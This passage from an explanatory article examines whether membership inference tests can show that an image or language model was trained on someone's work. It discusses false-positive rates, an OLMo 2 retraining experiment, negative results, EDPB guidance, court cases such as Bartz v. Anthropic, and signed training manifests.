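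A tester of a language model can in principle correct for the relatives, but only if she knows what they are. With eight relatives in the training data and only one in the shadow models, the false-positive rate was 70% instead of the intended 5%. It fell to 19% with two relatives in the shadow models and 6% with four. On the open web, nobody can list every reposted version of an article or photograph.

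For both kinds of model, tests can still detect that similar records were in the training set when the exact record was not, with an AUC of 0.98 for the news articles and 0.69 for the images. How much this helps an owner depends on what the similar records are. If they are crops of her own photograph, the developer still used her work, but if they are another photographer's nearly identical pictures of the same landmark, her accusation would be wrong. Adding a randomly chosen mark to her photograph before publishing it helps to distinguish these cases, since a crop of the published version generally keeps the mark and the other photographer's pictures never had it.

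*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with an interest in the outcome can also change the verdict by altering the images submitted for testing.

### When the tester can repeat the training

Banaei and colleagues measured how well a test works when almost nothing about the training is secret. They used OLMo 2, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the training data, the recipe and the order in which the model processed the data. They repeated a training stage of 50 billion tokens (word pieces) for the version with 1 billion weights, replacing about 0.2% of the data with new documents. They had 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. They could then compare their model with the institute's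 own, which was trained without those documents, but a real tester would have no such model for comparison.

Training on a document once raised the probability the model assigned to it on average, but rarely by enough to identify it. With the exact comparison model, the AUC was 0.767, and a single threshold detected 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Separate thresholds for each source raised this to 16.5%. The log-probability of scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted also rose, by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on other papers from the same source. This is more than the 0.023 that came from inserting a particular paper, so a tester without matched non-members could easily mistake the general effect for membership.

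Use of a whole collection was much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs and the exact comparison model, the test detected use 80% of the time at an error rate of 5%. A court would probably want a lower error rate, and by the usual normal approximation a rate of 0.1% would take roughly 30 pairs. The test needed 14 pairs with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the published version of the model from before this training stage.

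These results resolve Zhang and colleagues' objection for open models, because a tester who can retrain a close comparison model can measure the false-positive rate. An outsider testing a closed classifier has no such comparison model unless the developer followed a standard training recipe on a public dataset.

### Negative results

A membership test that fails to flag an image is very weak evidence that the developer did not use it. A negative result multiplies the odds of membership by

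(1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

LiRA detected fewer than 1% of members on ImageNet, so a negative result multiplies the odds of membership by about 0.99. If the probability of membership was 50% before the test, it is 49.8% afterwards. For OLMo 2, the detection rate was 3.8% even with a perfect comparison model, and the probability would fall from 50% to 49.3%.

For a whole collection, a negative result can be stronger evidence. If a test detects use 80% of the time and has a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative result lowers the probability of use from 50% to about 17%. But the tester has to know the detection rate, which depends on how the developer trained the network and how much of the collection went in. Even the coin-toss scheme missed most CIFAR-10 networks when only 1% of the training images were marked, so a negative result there would have been weak evidence.

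### Regulators and courts

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers when a developer may claim that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The claim holds only if the likelihood of obtaining people's data from the model, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. The developer should have tested the model against several attacks, including membership inference. The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, so it assumes what an owner in a provenance dispute is trying to prove, that the data was used in training. The research it cites on inference includes Zhang and colleagues' paper.

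The EDPB also says that resisting well-known attacks in such tests is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It says regulators should also look at the developer's documentation, and if they cannot confirm from it that the measures were effective, they may conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. According to Jebreel and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST and the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, likewise consider membership inference a possible breach of the confidentiality of training data.

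In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court held that training on books did not violate copyright, and it had better evidence of what the model was trained on than a test could provide. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. They expect technical evidence to matter more in disputes where the company admits nothing. The admissibility of such evidence in US federal courts depends on its reliability, so an unknown false-positive rate is a serious weakness.

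In *Like Company v Google*, a case before the EU's Court of Justice about news articles and the Gemini chatbot, Szpunar (2026) concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible. His opinion of 3 November 2026 advises the judges but does not bind them.

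Proof that a model was trained on a work may also not settle whether the model itself infringes copyright. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending US lawsuits over generative AI. Lemley, who has represented defendants in some of these cases, and Cooper expect courts to find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work without much difficulty. If courts took the same view of classifiers, slightly higher confidence on an image would fall far short of a copy, and the image's owner would have to base her claim on the copying that took place while the developer assembled the training set.

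### Test results alongside training records

The case for membership tests is that courts routinely weigh uncertain evidence together with other facts. Suppose a photographer's server logs show that the developer's software downloaded her gallery. The logs already make it more likely that the developer trained on her photos, so a positive test result that would mean little by itself can be persuasive.

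Jebreel and colleagues call for 95% precision when 10% of the candidate images were in the training set, so that a developer cannot plausibly deny a positive result for a single image. That requires a likelihood ratio of at least 171. LiRA's ImageNet figures imply a ratio of about 850, but only at a threshold that an outsider could not set that precisely.

Zhang and colleagues would object that the strength of a positive result is unknown, because it depends on the false-positive rate. A court could order the developer to give an expert the training data and recipe, so that the expert could estimate this rate by training comparison networks, but an expert with the training data can search it for the photograph directly. Membership tests are most useful before that point, and Rezaei and Liu recommend them for the investigation phase, as a reason to look for further evidence. They could also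 help check records that a developer has handed over, since strong results for marked images that the records do not list would suggest that the records are incomplete.

Good documentation shows where training data came from more directly than any test can. The EDPB asks regulators to check whether a developer's documentation covers each source of training data, including the relevant web addresses. When the training set may contain close variants of a record, Liu and colleagues recommend that testers give no verdict on the exact record and report at most that the model trained on something similar. To establish whether the exact record was used, they recommend external evidence such as inspection of the training set, signed manifests and system access logs.

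At the time of training, a developer could digitally sign a manifest that lists a cryptographic fingerprint of every training file. The owner of a photograph could then compute its fingerprint and look it up. If the developer resized or re-encoded the file, its fingerprint would be completely different, so she would also need to search by visual similarity. The signature shows that nobody has changed the list since it was signed, but not that the developer listed every file.

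| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used this image | A record of the file in the training set, or a ranking test on a version the owner drew at random before publication | Without either, a close variant in the training set can produce the same result, and nobody outside can measure the false-positive rate |
| The developer used something like this image | A membership test calibrated on networks trained without the image or its variants | The network may respond strongly because the image is easy, and the tester may be unable to train suitable comparison networks |
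| The developer used this collection | A difference between the published images and others from the same collection that the owner withheld at random | Comparison images from another source differ in style or difficulty, which looks like use |
| The developer used this marked collection | Secret random marks fixed before release, and a match too unlikely to be chance | The developer trained on too few marked images, or removed the marks, so the test misses real use |
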